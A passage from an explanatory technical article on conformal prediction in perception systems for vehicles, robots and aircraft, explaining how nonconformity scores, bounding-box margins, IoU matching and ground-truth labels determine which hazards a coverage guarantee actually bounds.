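# Conformal Prediction in Perception: How Scores and Labels Decide Which Hazards Are Covered

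## What conformal coverage promises and when it bounds a hazard

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user picks in advance, say 95%. It suits neural networks because it treats the model as a black box and assumes nothing about how its errors are distributed. Researchers have applied it to perception systems for trains, drones and walking robots, where the "answer" is a description of the machine's surroundings.

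A perception system's description of a scene can be correct by the standard its designers set, and the machine can still drive into something. How often that can happen depends on the nonconformity score and the ground-truth labels that people choose. The score is a number for how badly a prediction disagrees with its label.

### Perception outputs and labels

An object detector takes an image or a laser scan and outputs a list of candidate objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) models each candidate as a bounding box (the coordinates of its corners), a probability for each of K possible classes, and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Most detectors produce far more candidates than there are objects. Non-maximum suppression removes near-duplicates, and a threshold on the confidence value discards most of what remains.

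Other perception models describe space directly instead of detecting objects. They label each region, often a small cube called a voxel, as occupied, free or unknown. Predicted boxes can also describe space. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) steer a four-legged robot through a room scattered with chairs by treating the union of all predicted boxes as occupied. Space outside the boxes counts as free if the robot's depth sensor can see it, and as unknown otherwise.

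Checking any of these outputs requires a ground-truth label. This is an annotation that everyone agrees to treat as correct, such as a box, a class or an occupied cell, and it describes an object only for a particular purpose. For *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) took 3,414 frames from videos of French railway lines and drew 3,508 boxes by hand, one around every visible signal. A worker standing on the track has no label in that dataset because the task was to detect signals.

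The usual measure of agreement between a labelled box A and a predicted box B is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The bars stand for area or volume. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If a car's labelled footprint is 4 by 2 metres and the predicted footprint is the same size but shifted one metre along the car's length, the two share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. The IoU is the same whether the error puts the car a metre too near or a metre too far away.

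### Split conformal prediction

The version of the method that nearly all perception work uses is split conformal prediction. It starts from a trained model and a calibration set, meaning n labelled examples that played no part in the training. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure for an arbitrary score:

1. Fix a score function s(x, y) that grows as the label y disagrees more with the model's prediction for the input x.
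2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. Here α is the miscoverage level, the largest error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose the model estimates the distance to the car ahead and the score is the absolute error in metres. With 199 calibration examples and α = 5%, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres and the model predicts 30 metres, the conformal set runs from 28.8 to 31.2 metres. With fewer than 19 examples, the rank exceeds the number of examples, so the threshold is infinite by convention and the set contains every possible distance.

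The guarantee is that a new label Y falls in the set C(X) at the chosen rate:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Both this event and its frequency are called coverage. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. If the new example and the n calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks among all the scores. With 199 calibration scores, the chance that the new score is among the lowest 190 of the 200 is 190/200, or 95%.

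That argument holds even if the model is bad or the score is poorly chosen. A bad model produces large sets with the same coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score produces sets too large to be informative. On a vehicle, the score also determines which mistakes count as errors.

Coverage also has a fairly tight upper limit, which the railway study quotes as 1 − α + 1/(n+1) for n calibration examples. A user who asks for 95% coverage therefore gets about 95%, and should expect the set to miss the label in about one case in twenty.

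Conformal coverage rests on one substantial assumption, exchangeability, which is hard to satisfy in driving. Developers may calibrate a model in summer and then use it in snow, and consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical. For the railway dataset, Andéol and colleagues kept at least five seconds between the detections they extracted, so that the same signal would not appear in many consecutive frames.

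Even where exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over scenes. If one scene in five is a night scene, coverage could be 99% in daylight and 79% at night. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, cite the known result that no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without extra assumptions about the data. Guarantees are possible for groups fixed in advance, as in class-conditional coverage.

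The coverage guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. An unlucky set gives a threshold that stays too low for the life of the product. To guard against this, Dixit and colleagues calibrate at a stricter level, chosen so that coverage meets the target with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set.

Coverage is all or nothing, so a labelled box that sticks out of the conformal set by one pixel counts the same as a box the set misses completely. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), replaces "covered or not" with a loss between 0 and some maximum B, such as the share of labelled pixels that the enlarged box leaves out. Increasing a parameter λ, such as the width of a margin, makes the sets larger and the loss smaller. The method picks the smallest λ for which (L₁(λ)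 + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n+1) ≤ α, where Lᵢ is the loss on calibration example i and the extra B is the largest possible loss on the unseen example. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. With a loss of 1 for a missed label and 0 for a covered one, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. The guarantee requires that the loss never rise as λ grows. The 2022 paper constructs losses that violate this condition and have an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to a more general property, stability, which roughly means that the chosen λ barely depends on any single example. The loss is still measured against the label, so it excludes anything the label omits.

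### From coverage to hazard

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as the ego vehicle (the one carrying the perception system) driving towards an obstacle it should stop for. In any scene where a hazard arises, the conformal set either contained the label or missed it. So the probability of a hazard splits in two:

P(hazard) = P(hazard and label missed) + P(hazard and label covered)

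The probability of a hazard together with a missed label cannot exceed the probability of a missed label, and calibration keeps that at or below α. Hence

**P(hazard) ≤ α + P(hazard and label covered)**

The term beside α is the probability of a hazard despite coverage. Calibration cannot estimate it, because a calibration score compares a prediction with a label, and that comparison includes neither the vehicle's path nor anything the annotators left out. With a million calibration examples, someone could know the miscoverage rate almost exactly and still not know whether the other term is zero or 10%.

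Kim and Kim (2026), in *KEPT*, prove a version of this inequality for vehicles in tunnels and mines, where smoke and fog make walls look farther away than they are. Their score is the estimated distance to the nearest wall minus the true distance, so it is positive when the error is dangerous. The calibrated threshold becomes a margin, and the vehicle's centre must stay out of a "keepout": all cells whose estimated wall distance is no more than the vehicle's radius plus that margin. If the vehicle is outside the keepout and the error is within the margin, the true clearance exceeds the radius. An unsafe position therefore requires either a missed error or an entry into the keepout, and

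P(vehicle in an unsafe cell) ≤ P(vehicle in the keepout) + α

This form is more useful than the general one because engineers can count keepout entries in flight without knowing where the walls really are. It works because Kim and Kim define the hazard, being too close to a wall, using the same distance they calibrate. They caution that a better planner, by reducing keepout entries, lowers the bound but does not by itself establish that the vehicle spent less time in unsafe cells.

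### When α alone is enough

The hazard despite coverage vanishes if every hazardous error is also a miscoverage. Two conditions together secure this.

The planner condition: the vehicle only takes actions that are safe for every label in the conformal set.

The label condition: an action that is safe for the true label is safe in the world.

If the prediction set contains the true label, the planner condition ensures that the action is safe for that label, and the label condition ensures that it is also safe in reality. A hazard can therefore occur only when the set misses the true label, which happens with probability at most α, so P(hazard) ≤ α.

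Zhao and colleagues prove the general result and apply it to stock-keeping for an online grocer. They consider a decision x, made before the true value d is known, and requirements of the form h(x, d) ≤ 0. If the decision meets all the requirements for every d in the conformal set, it meets them for the true d with at least the coverage probability. (They write α for the coverage, where most authors write 1 − α.) The label condition is implicit in the notation, since every requirement is a function of only x and d. This restriction matters little for a grocer, because d is the demand itself. In perception, d is a box that an annotator drew, and no function of the box can express a collision with something outside it.

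Engineers can build the planner condition into a system, but the vehicle may then be left with no permitted action. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) study an aircraft that follows a taxiway centreline by camera, using a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. A network sorts each image into one of 15 states (five sideways offsets times three headings), and conformal prediction turns its output into a set of states. A "shield" then permits only steering actions that are acceptable in every state of the set. Higher coverage made failures rarer, but it also made the sets larger, and a large set may leave no such action, so the robot gets stuck. At 95% coverage the robot completed its run more often than one whose shield took the network's single best guess as true. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often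 that it completed its run less often than the best-guess robot.

Dixit and colleagues meet the planner condition while leaving the robot freer to move. Their planner keeps the robot inside the calibrated free space and rejects any state from which a collision would be unavoidable. As the robot moves, it intersects successive views of the occupied space, so the inflated boxes shrink quickly. In trials with 30 different chair arrangements in a real 8-by-8-metre room, the guaranteed safety rate was 85%, and the robot stayed safe in 90% of the trials.

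The label condition is harder to meet, because engineering inside the vehicle cannot secure it. Authors mostly assume it or define the problem so that it holds. *CoSMO* (2026) studies robots whose required clearance depends on the type of obstacle, and its main safety theorem begins "With reliable obstacle detection". The calibrated part of the system sets how much distance to keep from each obstacle on the map. The theorem does not cover obstacles missing from the map, and the calibration does not test for them. Dixit and colleagues assume static obstacles. During calibration, they also remove the labels of objects the robot cannot see from a given position, and they rely on the planner to avoid those objects by keeping out of unknown space. This is reasonable, but safety around hidden objects then depends on the planner and on a correct map of what is unknown.

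### Coverage where the planner goes

The error rate α becomes less reliable once the vehicle acts on the conformal sets, because the planner's decisions then affect which scenes come next, and those decisions depend on the same perception model whose errors are in question. If the model tends to miss chairs from one particular angle, the planner treats the space they occupy as free and steers the vehicle toward it. Dixit and colleagues call this effect closed-loop distribution shift.

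The researchers measured the effect of this shift by comparing two calibrations of the same detector, both aiming for a misdetection rate of at most 15%. The conventional one averaged over environments and robot positions. It enlarged the boxes by a parameter of only 0.05 metres, and in 54% of simulated trials the robot classified part of a chair as free space. When the researchers changed one weight in the planner's cost function without changing perception, this rose to 64%. Only part of the excess over 15% comes from the shift, because the calibration averaged over single positions, whereas a trial counted as a failure if the robot made this error at any moment. Whatever the cause, a developer who took 15% as the risk per run would have greatly underestimated it.

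Their own calibration gives each environment a single score, the smallest inflation that encloses all the visible labelled boxes from each of 2,000 sampled robot positions. Coverage then holds in a new room whichever of those positions the planner visits. The inflation parameter grew from 0.05 to 0.75 metres, and misdetections fell to 0% with the original planner weight and 2% with the changed one.

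Others acknowledge the gap without closing it. Kim and Kim explicitly assume for their inequality that coverage holds at the cell the vehicle actually occupies, and they point out that ordinary calibration does not imply this. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on images from random robot positions. A shielded robot would visit a different mix of states, so they leave a safety guarantee for their shield to future work.

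The choice of unit also matters because α is a rate per scene, and a vehicle meets many scenes per trip. Kim and Kim note that bounding the risk of a whole flight with T checks by adding up the risks would require a miscoverage level of α/T for each check. At ten checks a second, one minute of flight gives T = 600, so keeping the total risk at 10% would require a level of 1 in 6,000 per check. By the rank formula, the threshold is then finite only if there are at least 5,999 calibration examples.

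### A covered label and a collision

Suppose a developer calibrates a vehicle detector at α = 5%, the planner is safe for every box in the conformal set, and coverage holds on the road exactly as it does in the calibration data. Annotators are instructed to draw a box around each motor vehicle. In 1% of scenes, a truck is towing a low trailer and the annotators have boxed only the truck. In these scenes, the conformal set contains the truck's box, but the ego vehicle pulls in behind the truck and hits the trailer.

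The label is covered in each of those scenes, so they all count toward the hazard despite coverage, and the bound is 5% + 1% = 6%. No assumption of conformal prediction has failed. Trailers are just as common in the calibration set as on the road, but the calibration set cannot expose the problem because its labels also box only the truck. The predicted box fits that label well, so the scene gets a low score. If anything, many such scenes would lower the threshold. A held-out test set labeled by the same annotators would confirm 95% coverage.

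Tightening α does not remove the problem either. At α = 1% the bound is 2%, at α = 0.1% it is 1.1%, and it never gets below 1% as long as the vehicle keeps hitting the trailers. A very wide margin might cover a short trailer by luck, but calibration does not ensure this. To find the missing 1%, someone has to check the vehicle's behaviour against other evidence about the world, such as collision records or a second round of labelling under a different rule.

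A crash in San Francisco on March 23, 2023 has a similar structure, though the published account does not involve conformal prediction. A driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car's system had perceived both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The system kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, but the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and struck the bus, at about 10 miles per hour according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

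The part of the bus that the car hit was visible to the car. If the system had placed the rear section about where it was, those frames would have counted as covered under a label that records only position and class. The error that led to the collision was in the bus's speed, which coverage under that label does not account for.

### A miscoverage that harms nobody

It is also common for a conformal set to miss a label without creating a hazard. For example, the labelled box of a van parked on the far side of the road may extend ten centimetres beyond the set, on the side facing away from traffic. The scene counts toward the 5% of misses allowed, but the ego vehicle drives past as it would have if the set had covered the box.

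Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, show how large this slack can be. In their simulations, a follower robot must keep a leader within its camera's range and field of view. They allow miscoverage of 1% when the leader is near the limits of that region, 10% in a middle zone and 45% well inside it. In the worst case these risks add up to 56%, which leaves a guaranteed success rate of 44%. The follower succeeded in 95% of 100 trials. Part of the gap arises because the sum treats the three risks as if they never overlapped. The rest, they explain, arises because a large error well inside the region usually violates no constraint.

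In the chair experiments, choosing the planner weight by misdetection rate alone would have selected the setting with more collisions. With the conventional calibration and the original planner weight, 54% of the simulated trials contained a misdetection and 14% ended in a collision. With the changed weight, misdetections rose to 64% and collisions fell to 2%.

Harmless misses and hidden trailers can sit in the same system. Here is the trailer example again, for 10,000 scenes, with the added supposition that one miscoverage in ten is dangerous:

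| | No hazard | Hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label covered | 9,400 | 100 | 9,500 |
| Label missed | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 9,850 | 150 | 10,000 |

Calibration fixes the right-hand column but not the split within each row. The true hazard rate is 1.5%, below the 5% that the developer advertised, so nobody looking at the totals would notice a problem. Yet two thirds of the hazards occur when the label is covered. If the developer lowers α from 5% to 1%, and a tenth of the remaining misses are still dangerous, the hazards from missed labels drop from 50 to 10. The 100 trailer collisions remain, so total hazards fall from 150 to 110, or by about a quarter.

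## Margins around bounding boxes

The most direct way to apply conformal prediction to an object detector is to enlarge each predicted box by a calibrated margin, so that it contains the labelled box at the chosen rate. De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022) proposed such margins for pedestrian detection in *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*, counting a labelled box as covered only if it lies entirely inside the enlarged one. Developers still have to choose how to measure a box's error, and that choice determines where the margin is wide and where it is narrow.

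### Scores and enlarged boxes

Write l, t, r and b for the left, top, right and bottom edges of the labelled box, in pixels from the top left corner of the image, and put a hat on the edges that the detector predicts. The additive score is the distance by which the label sticks out on each side:

(l̂ − l, t̂ − t, r − r̂, b − b̂)

A negative entry means that the predicted box extends past the label on that side. The multiplicative score divides the horizontal errors by the predicted width ŵ and the vertical errors by the predicted height ĥ:

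((l̂ − l)/ŵ, (t̂ − t)/ĥ, (r − r̂)/ŵ, (b − b̂)/ĥ)

Both scores yield four numbers per box, whereas split conformal prediction sorts single numbers. One remedy is to calibrate each side separately, with thresholds q₁ to q₄ for left, top, right and bottom. If each side misses with probability at most α/4, the chance that any side misses is at most α. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. Alternatively, as Andéol and colleagues proposed in their railway study, developers can keep only the largest of the four errors as the score of the whole box and calibrate one threshold q at level α. The enlarged boxes then have these edges:

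| | Per-side thresholds, each at α/4 | Maximum over sides, one threshold at α |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | l̂ − q₁, t̂ − q₂, r̂ + q₃, b̂ + q₄ | l̂ − q, t̂ − q, r̂ + q, b̂ + q |
| Multiplicative | l̂ − ŵq₁, t̂ − ĥq₂, r̂ + ŵq₃, b̂ + ĥq₄ | l̂ − ŵq, t̂ − ĥq, r̂ + ŵq, b̂ + ĥq |

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which no two sides miss on the same box. A box that is too small often misses on several sides at once, so per-side margins tend to be larger than necessary. They also require more data: at α = 10%, a per-side threshold is finite only with at least 39 calibration boxes, compared with 9 for the maximum score.

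With the maximum score, however, one side with large errors sets the margin for all four. Cyusa Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues (2024), in *Copula-based conformal prediction for object detection*, compared the maximum score with the Bonferroni correction on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. They measured the size of the conformal set as the product of the widths of its four edge intervals. The maximum score gave sets 39% smaller than the Bonferroni correction at 90% coverage, but 9% larger at 99%. Their method, which estimates how the errors on the four sides depend on each other and divides the permitted misses accordingly, gave smaller sets than either.

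Per-side thresholds can also correct a consistent bias. *TriCCOT* (2026), which describes a detector for objects in space, notes that the corrections may differ in sign, so a side can move inward. At α = 10%, the left edge moves inward if the detector places it too far out on about 97.5% of the calibration boxes.

### Which errors count as equal

Under the additive score, a ten-pixel error counts the same on every box, but the physical size of that error grows with the object's distance from the camera. In the pinhole camera model, an object S metres across at a distance of Z metres appears f × S/Z pixels across, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, ten pixels correspond to 0.1 metres sideways at a distance of 10 metres and to 0.5 metres at 50 metres. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 170 pixels tall at 10 metres and 34 at 50 metres, so a ten-pixel margin above the head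 is 6% of the near pedestrian's height and 29% of the distant one's.

Under the multiplicative score, a 10-pixel error on the distant pedestrian counts the same as a 50-pixel error on the near one. A margin of 10% of the pedestrian's height is 17 pixels at 10 metres and 3.4 pixels at 50 metres, but it is 17 centimetres at both distances. A fixed pixel margin covers more centimetres the farther away the pedestrian is.

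De Grancey and colleagues chose additive margins for pedestrians. Andéol and colleagues report that the reason was operational, because people close to the vehicle have large boxes, which a proportional margin would enlarge too much to be useful. Distant pedestrians can make this worse by raising the calibrated proportion. An error of five pixels on a person ten pixels wide is 50%, and a 50% margin on each side doubles the width of every box. The objection is weaker for a planner that works in metres, because half the width of a pedestrian is about 25 centimetres at any distance.

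Fixed margins can be too small for objects close to the vehicle. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) calibrated fixed-width intervals on BDD100K for 90% coverage. The intervals met the target on average for each class of object, but they covered small objects well and significantly undercovered large ones, meaning boxes with an area of more than 96 × 96 pixels. With the camera above, a pedestrian half a metre wide enters that group just inside 10 metres. Misses are therefore concentrated among objects that are near or very big, which are often the ones the vehicle has least time to avoid. These misses may be small in metres, though, since 15 pixels at a distance of five metres is 7.5 centimetres. Timans and colleagues got more balanced coverage by scaling the intervals with the disagreement among several detectors,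 but this made the intervals wider on average and somewhat lowered coverage of small objects.

### Oversized boxes

The additive and multiplicative scores above are one-sided, because they penalize a box only for leaving out part of the label. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the pavement 20 metres ahead, and the detector draws a box that extends 60 pixels too far toward the road. At that distance, 60 pixels is 1.2 metres, which may put the edge of the box in the vehicle's lane. The error on that side is −60 pixels, which ranks better than the 0 of a perfect prediction. The scene counts as covered even if the vehicle brakes for empty road.

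Calibration removes only constant oversizing. If a detector adds 30 pixels to every side of every box, all additive errors fall by 30, the threshold falls by 30, and the final boxes are the same as they would be without the added pixels. If it oversizes only one box in ten, those boxes have the lowest errors, and the threshold is the same whether they exceed their labels by one pixel or by 600.

A box drawn where there is no object gets no score during calibration, because there is no label to compare it with. On the road, the system still adds the margin to such a box, which makes the false obstacle larger. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so developers have to limit it by means other than these scores.

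A two-sided score counts errors in both directions. For an edge at coordinate c, it is the absolute error |ĉ − c|, which gives the interval from ĉ − q to ĉ + q. The intervals for the four edges define an outer box and an inner box, and the label is covered when all its edges lie between the two. Timans and colleagues suggest that a vehicle avoid the outer box and that a robot picking up objects use the inner box as a reliable zone to grip.

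Adding an inner box requires a wider margin. Suppose the edge errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, and the margins are calibrated at α = 10% with the Bonferroni correction. The one-sided margin is then 7.8 pixels and the two-sided margin is 9.0, because oversized boxes now count towards the permitted misses. The inner box can also vanish when the object is small in the image. A pedestrian half a metre wide appears ten pixels wide at 50 metres, so taking nine pixels off each side leaves no inner box.

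Two-sided intervals do not prevent needless braking by themselves, because a planner that avoids the outer box brakes even for the parts that are empty. But the gap between the inner and outer boxes measures how much of the outer box may be empty, and engineers can use it to choose between braking hard and slowing down for a better look.

### Margins scaled by the detector's uncertainty

Fixed and proportional margins do not account for how hard a particular object is to locate. A scaled score divides the error by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty, σ̂, so the score is |ĉ − c|/σ̂ and the interval runs from ĉ − qσ̂ to ĉ + qσ̂. A 20-pixel error with a σ̂ of 10 pixels then has the same score, 2, as a 4-pixel error with a σ̂ of 2 pixels.

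In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They trained a detector to output a variance along with each edge and compared scaled with fixed intervals on three driving datasets: KITTI, BDD100K and CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. For each dataset, they averaged the results over 100 random splits, using 80% of the predictions for calibration and 20% for evaluation. The IoU here compares the label with the outer box, so a higher value means a tighter fit.

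| Dataset | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, scaled | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Coverage looks low because the study sets α = 10% for each edge, which guarantees only 60% for the whole box. A 90% guarantee would require α = 2.5% per edge.

Scaling tightened the fit on every dataset but lowered box coverage by two to three percentage points. Ries and colleagues say the improvement came without a sacrifice in coverage, which is true of the 60% guarantee but not of the measured rates. Fixed and scaled intervals both miss about one edge in ten by construction, but the misses with fixed intervals probably cluster on the same difficult boxes, which leaves more boxes wholly covered. For a safety claim about whole boxes, a comparison at equal box coverage would be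 fairer. Some gain would likely remain, because the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to interval width, also improved by 8% to 18%.

To test performance under distribution shift, the researchers applied their BDD100K-trained detector to CODA without retraining it. Scaling raised the IoU most on CODA, by 5.7 percentage points, and by 6.3 when they also recalibrated the uncertainty estimates. But when the detector had located an object poorly, the outer box contained the label noticeably less often on CODA than on the other two datasets.

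Ries and colleagues drew both their calibration and evaluation data from CODA, so the two sets match and the shift is between training and calibration. Coverage of 70% to 72% is therefore consistent with the theory, although they cite CODA as an illustration of what happens when exchangeability fails. The experiment does not test what happens when a vehicle calibrated on ordinary roads encounters scenes like CODA's. Scaled margins could perform badly there, because they are thinnest where the detector is most confident, and a detector in unfamiliar surroundings can be confident and wrong.

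### From an image box to a distance

A planner needs to know how far away an obstacle is, and the same margin in pixels can change the inferred distance by very different amounts. With a single camera, one way to infer the distance Z is from the height h of the box, if the object's true height H is known: Z = f × H/h, where f is the focal length in pixels. For the 1.7-metre pedestrian at 50 metres, a margin of ten pixels above and below increases the height of the box from 34 to 54 pixels, which reduces the inferred distance to about 31 metres. At 10 metres, the same margin increases the height from 170 to 190 pixels, which reduces the inferred distance only to about 9 metres.

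If the assumed height is right and the label spans the whole body, an enlarged box that covers the label never gives a distance greater than the true one, because the box is at least as tall as the label. The drawback is that the vehicle reacts to distant pedestrians as if they were much closer. A two-sided interval also gives an upper limit on the distance. Taking ten pixels off both the top and the bottom of the 34-pixel box leaves 14 pixels, which corresponds to 121 metres, so the pedestrian could be anywhere between 31 and 121 metres away. For the near pedestrian, the same calculation gives 8.9 to 11.3 metres.

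This calculation depends on the assumed height of 1.7 metres. A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres appears 55 pixels tall, and a system that assumes the child is an adult calculates a distance of 31 metres. Adding ten pixels above and below makes the box 75 pixels tall and reduces the calculated distance to 22.7 metres. The enlarged box contains the label, but the distance is still 2.7 metres too long.

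Other distance cues depend on other assumptions. If a camera is mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away appear 30 pixels below the horizon, so the bottom edge of the box also indicates distance. If braking tips the vehicle's nose down by half a degree, the image shifts up by about 9 pixels. Unless the system corrects for the tilt, it then estimates the distance as about 70 metres. Annotators draw the label on the same shifted image, so the box error does not change.

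Everything along a ray from the camera lands on the same pixel, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can have identical boxes. Covering the box places the object somewhere in the pyramid of rays that pass through it, which extends from the lens to the horizon. Estimating the distance requires additional information, such as an assumed object height or the assumption that the road is flat, and the score does not measure errors in that information.

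### Runway detection and the position of an aircraft

The same problem arises in vision-based landing systems, over several kilometres. Typically, a detector finds the runway and crops the image to it, a second model locates the runway's corners in the crop, and a solver computes the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from the corners. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) calibrates the detector. The crop has to contain the entire runway, because the pose becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, but too large a crop makes the corner locations less precise.

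The researchers trained two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic images of landing approaches and tested them on a mix of real and synthetic images. They set α = 30% and used per-side thresholds with the Bonferroni correction, testing additive and multiplicative margins separately. Coverage was 74% to 77%, against the guaranteed 70%, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. For YOLOv5, the multiplicative margins were larger in pixels than the additive ones (12.2 against 8.8 on average) but stretched the boxes less (by 13% in linear size against 16%). This fits the earlier arithmetic, since a proportional margin adds most of its pixels to runways that already fill much of the image.

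The study also introduces a conformal version of mean average precision, the metric detection researchers usually report. Mean average precision combines how many of a detector's boxes are correct with how many of the objects it finds. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the label is high enough. The conformal version also requires the box to contain the whole label. Without margins, almost every box overlapped the runway well but cut some of it off, so YOLOv5 scored 96.9 out of 100 on the ordinary metric and 0.8 on the conformal one, and YOLOv6 scored 98.1 and 1.3.

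With margins, the conformal metric rose to between 53 and 57, while the ordinary one fell to between 93 and 97. The researchers also averaged over looser containment requirements, from 80% of the label's area upward. By this measure the detectors scored 47 and 52 before calibration and 81 to 82 after it, which means many of the original boxes had missed only a small part of the runway. Because of its IoU requirement, the metric is sensitive to oversized boxes, unlike the one-sided calibration score. Some boxes that had counted as correct fell below an IoU of 0.5 once the margin was added.

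A level of α = 30% lets the detector cut off part of the runway in three images out of ten, so it suits a demonstration better than real landings. A stricter level would widen the margins but still would not bound the error in the aircraft's position, which the study does not measure. Even when the crop contains the whole runway, the second stage has to locate the corners, and a larger crop does not make it more accurate.

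Small corner errors cause large distance errors at long range. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide appears 15 pixels wide from 3 kilometres away. If a one-pixel error in one edge makes the width 16 pixels, the distance inferred from the width alone is 2.8 kilometres. A solver that uses all four corners has more information, but Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that the solution becomes sensitive to small pixel errors at low altitude.

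Making a claim about position therefore requires propagating the corner errors through the geometry. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) does this by converting the uncertainty of each corner into an ellipsoid that should contain the aircraft's true position with 95% probability. Valentin and colleagues add a check during flight that projects the runway's known corners back into the image from the estimated pose and rejects the estimate if they differ too much from the predicted corners, given the predicted uncertainties.

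Such a check can pass even when the estimated pose is wrong. Four corners supply eight pixel coordinates, and a pose has six unknowns, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for testing consistency. If errors happen to move the corners to where they would appear from a different position, the solver returns that position and the check passes. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a protection level, an upper bound on the pose error that holds with a specified probability even if an undetected fault has corrupted the corners. The system marks itself as unavailable if this bound exceeds the alert limit, the largest error tolerable for safe operation.

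The protection level would be infinite without any assumptions about faults, so Bruvik and colleagues restrict these to a list of possible faults with assigned probabilities and model ordinary corner errors as Gaussian. They cite work by Yang and Pavone that avoids the Gaussian assumption by calibrating conformal sets for keypoints such as corners and converting these into a set of possible poses. Coverage then applies to the aircraft's position, provided the keypoints' three-dimensional coordinates and the camera model are correct.

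## Matching predictions to objects, and the objects that are missed

A landing image contains one runway, so there is little doubt about which label a predicted box belongs to. But a street scene may contain twenty labelled objects and thirty predicted boxes, in no common order, so a rule is needed to match predictions to labels before errors can be computed. This rule also determines which objects are included in calibration.

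### The IoU cut-off

Developers usually use Hungarian matching, which pairs labelled and predicted boxes one to one so that the pairs agree as well as possible overall. They then discard any pair whose IoU is below a cut-off, which Timans and colleagues set at 0.5 and Andéol and colleagues set at 0.3 for railway signals. An unmatched labelled object has no predicted box to compare with, so it gets no score and is left out of the calibration set.

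As both teams point out, the guarantee holds only for objects that the detector finds. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector misses 20 of them. With box-wise coverage of 90%, the enlarged boxes contain 72 of the 80 detected pedestrians. Of the 28 uncovered pedestrians, eight have a box that cuts off part of them and 20 have no matched box. Lowering α to 1% would raise the number covered to about 79, but no value of α can raise it above 80.

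A detector can even appear to improve by missing more pedestrians. If the developer raises the confidence threshold until the detector misses 40 of 100 pedestrians, the remaining 60 are probably the close, unobstructed ones, which are easier to locate. The calibrated margin shrinks and measured coverage stays at 90%, but the boxes now contain only 54 of the 100 pedestrians. Any study that averages over predictions has the same problem. Ries and colleagues report coverage over 1,589 predictions on KITTI, and a pedestrian for whom the detector drew no box cannot lower the reported coverage.

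The cut-off also limits how large an error calibration can record. If a pair has an IoU of at least t, at least a share t of the labelled box lies inside the predicted one, so the labelled box cannot extend past the predicted one on any side by more than 1 − t of its own width or height. For a pedestrian 50 pixels wide, that limit is 25 pixels sideways with a cut-off of 0.5 and 35 pixels with a cut-off of 0.3.

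Suppose a predicted box is the right size but sits 20 pixels too far to the left of that pedestrian. The predicted and true boxes share 30 pixels of width and together span 70, so the IoU is 0.43. With a cut-off of 0.3, the boxes match and the 20-pixel error pushes the margin up. If the cut-off is 0.5, the pedestrian counts as missed and the error is left out of calibration, even though a margin could correct it. A stricter cut-off therefore tends to produce narrower margins and a guarantee that applies to fewer objects.

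### The railway-signal experiment

Andéol and colleagues measured how much this matters on their 3,414 images of French railway lines. They tested YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet. For the pretrained versions, they used 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. They also fine-tuned YOLOv5m and DETR on 1,414 of the images, which left 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Throughout, they set α to 10% and both the IoU cut-off and the confidence threshold to 0.3.

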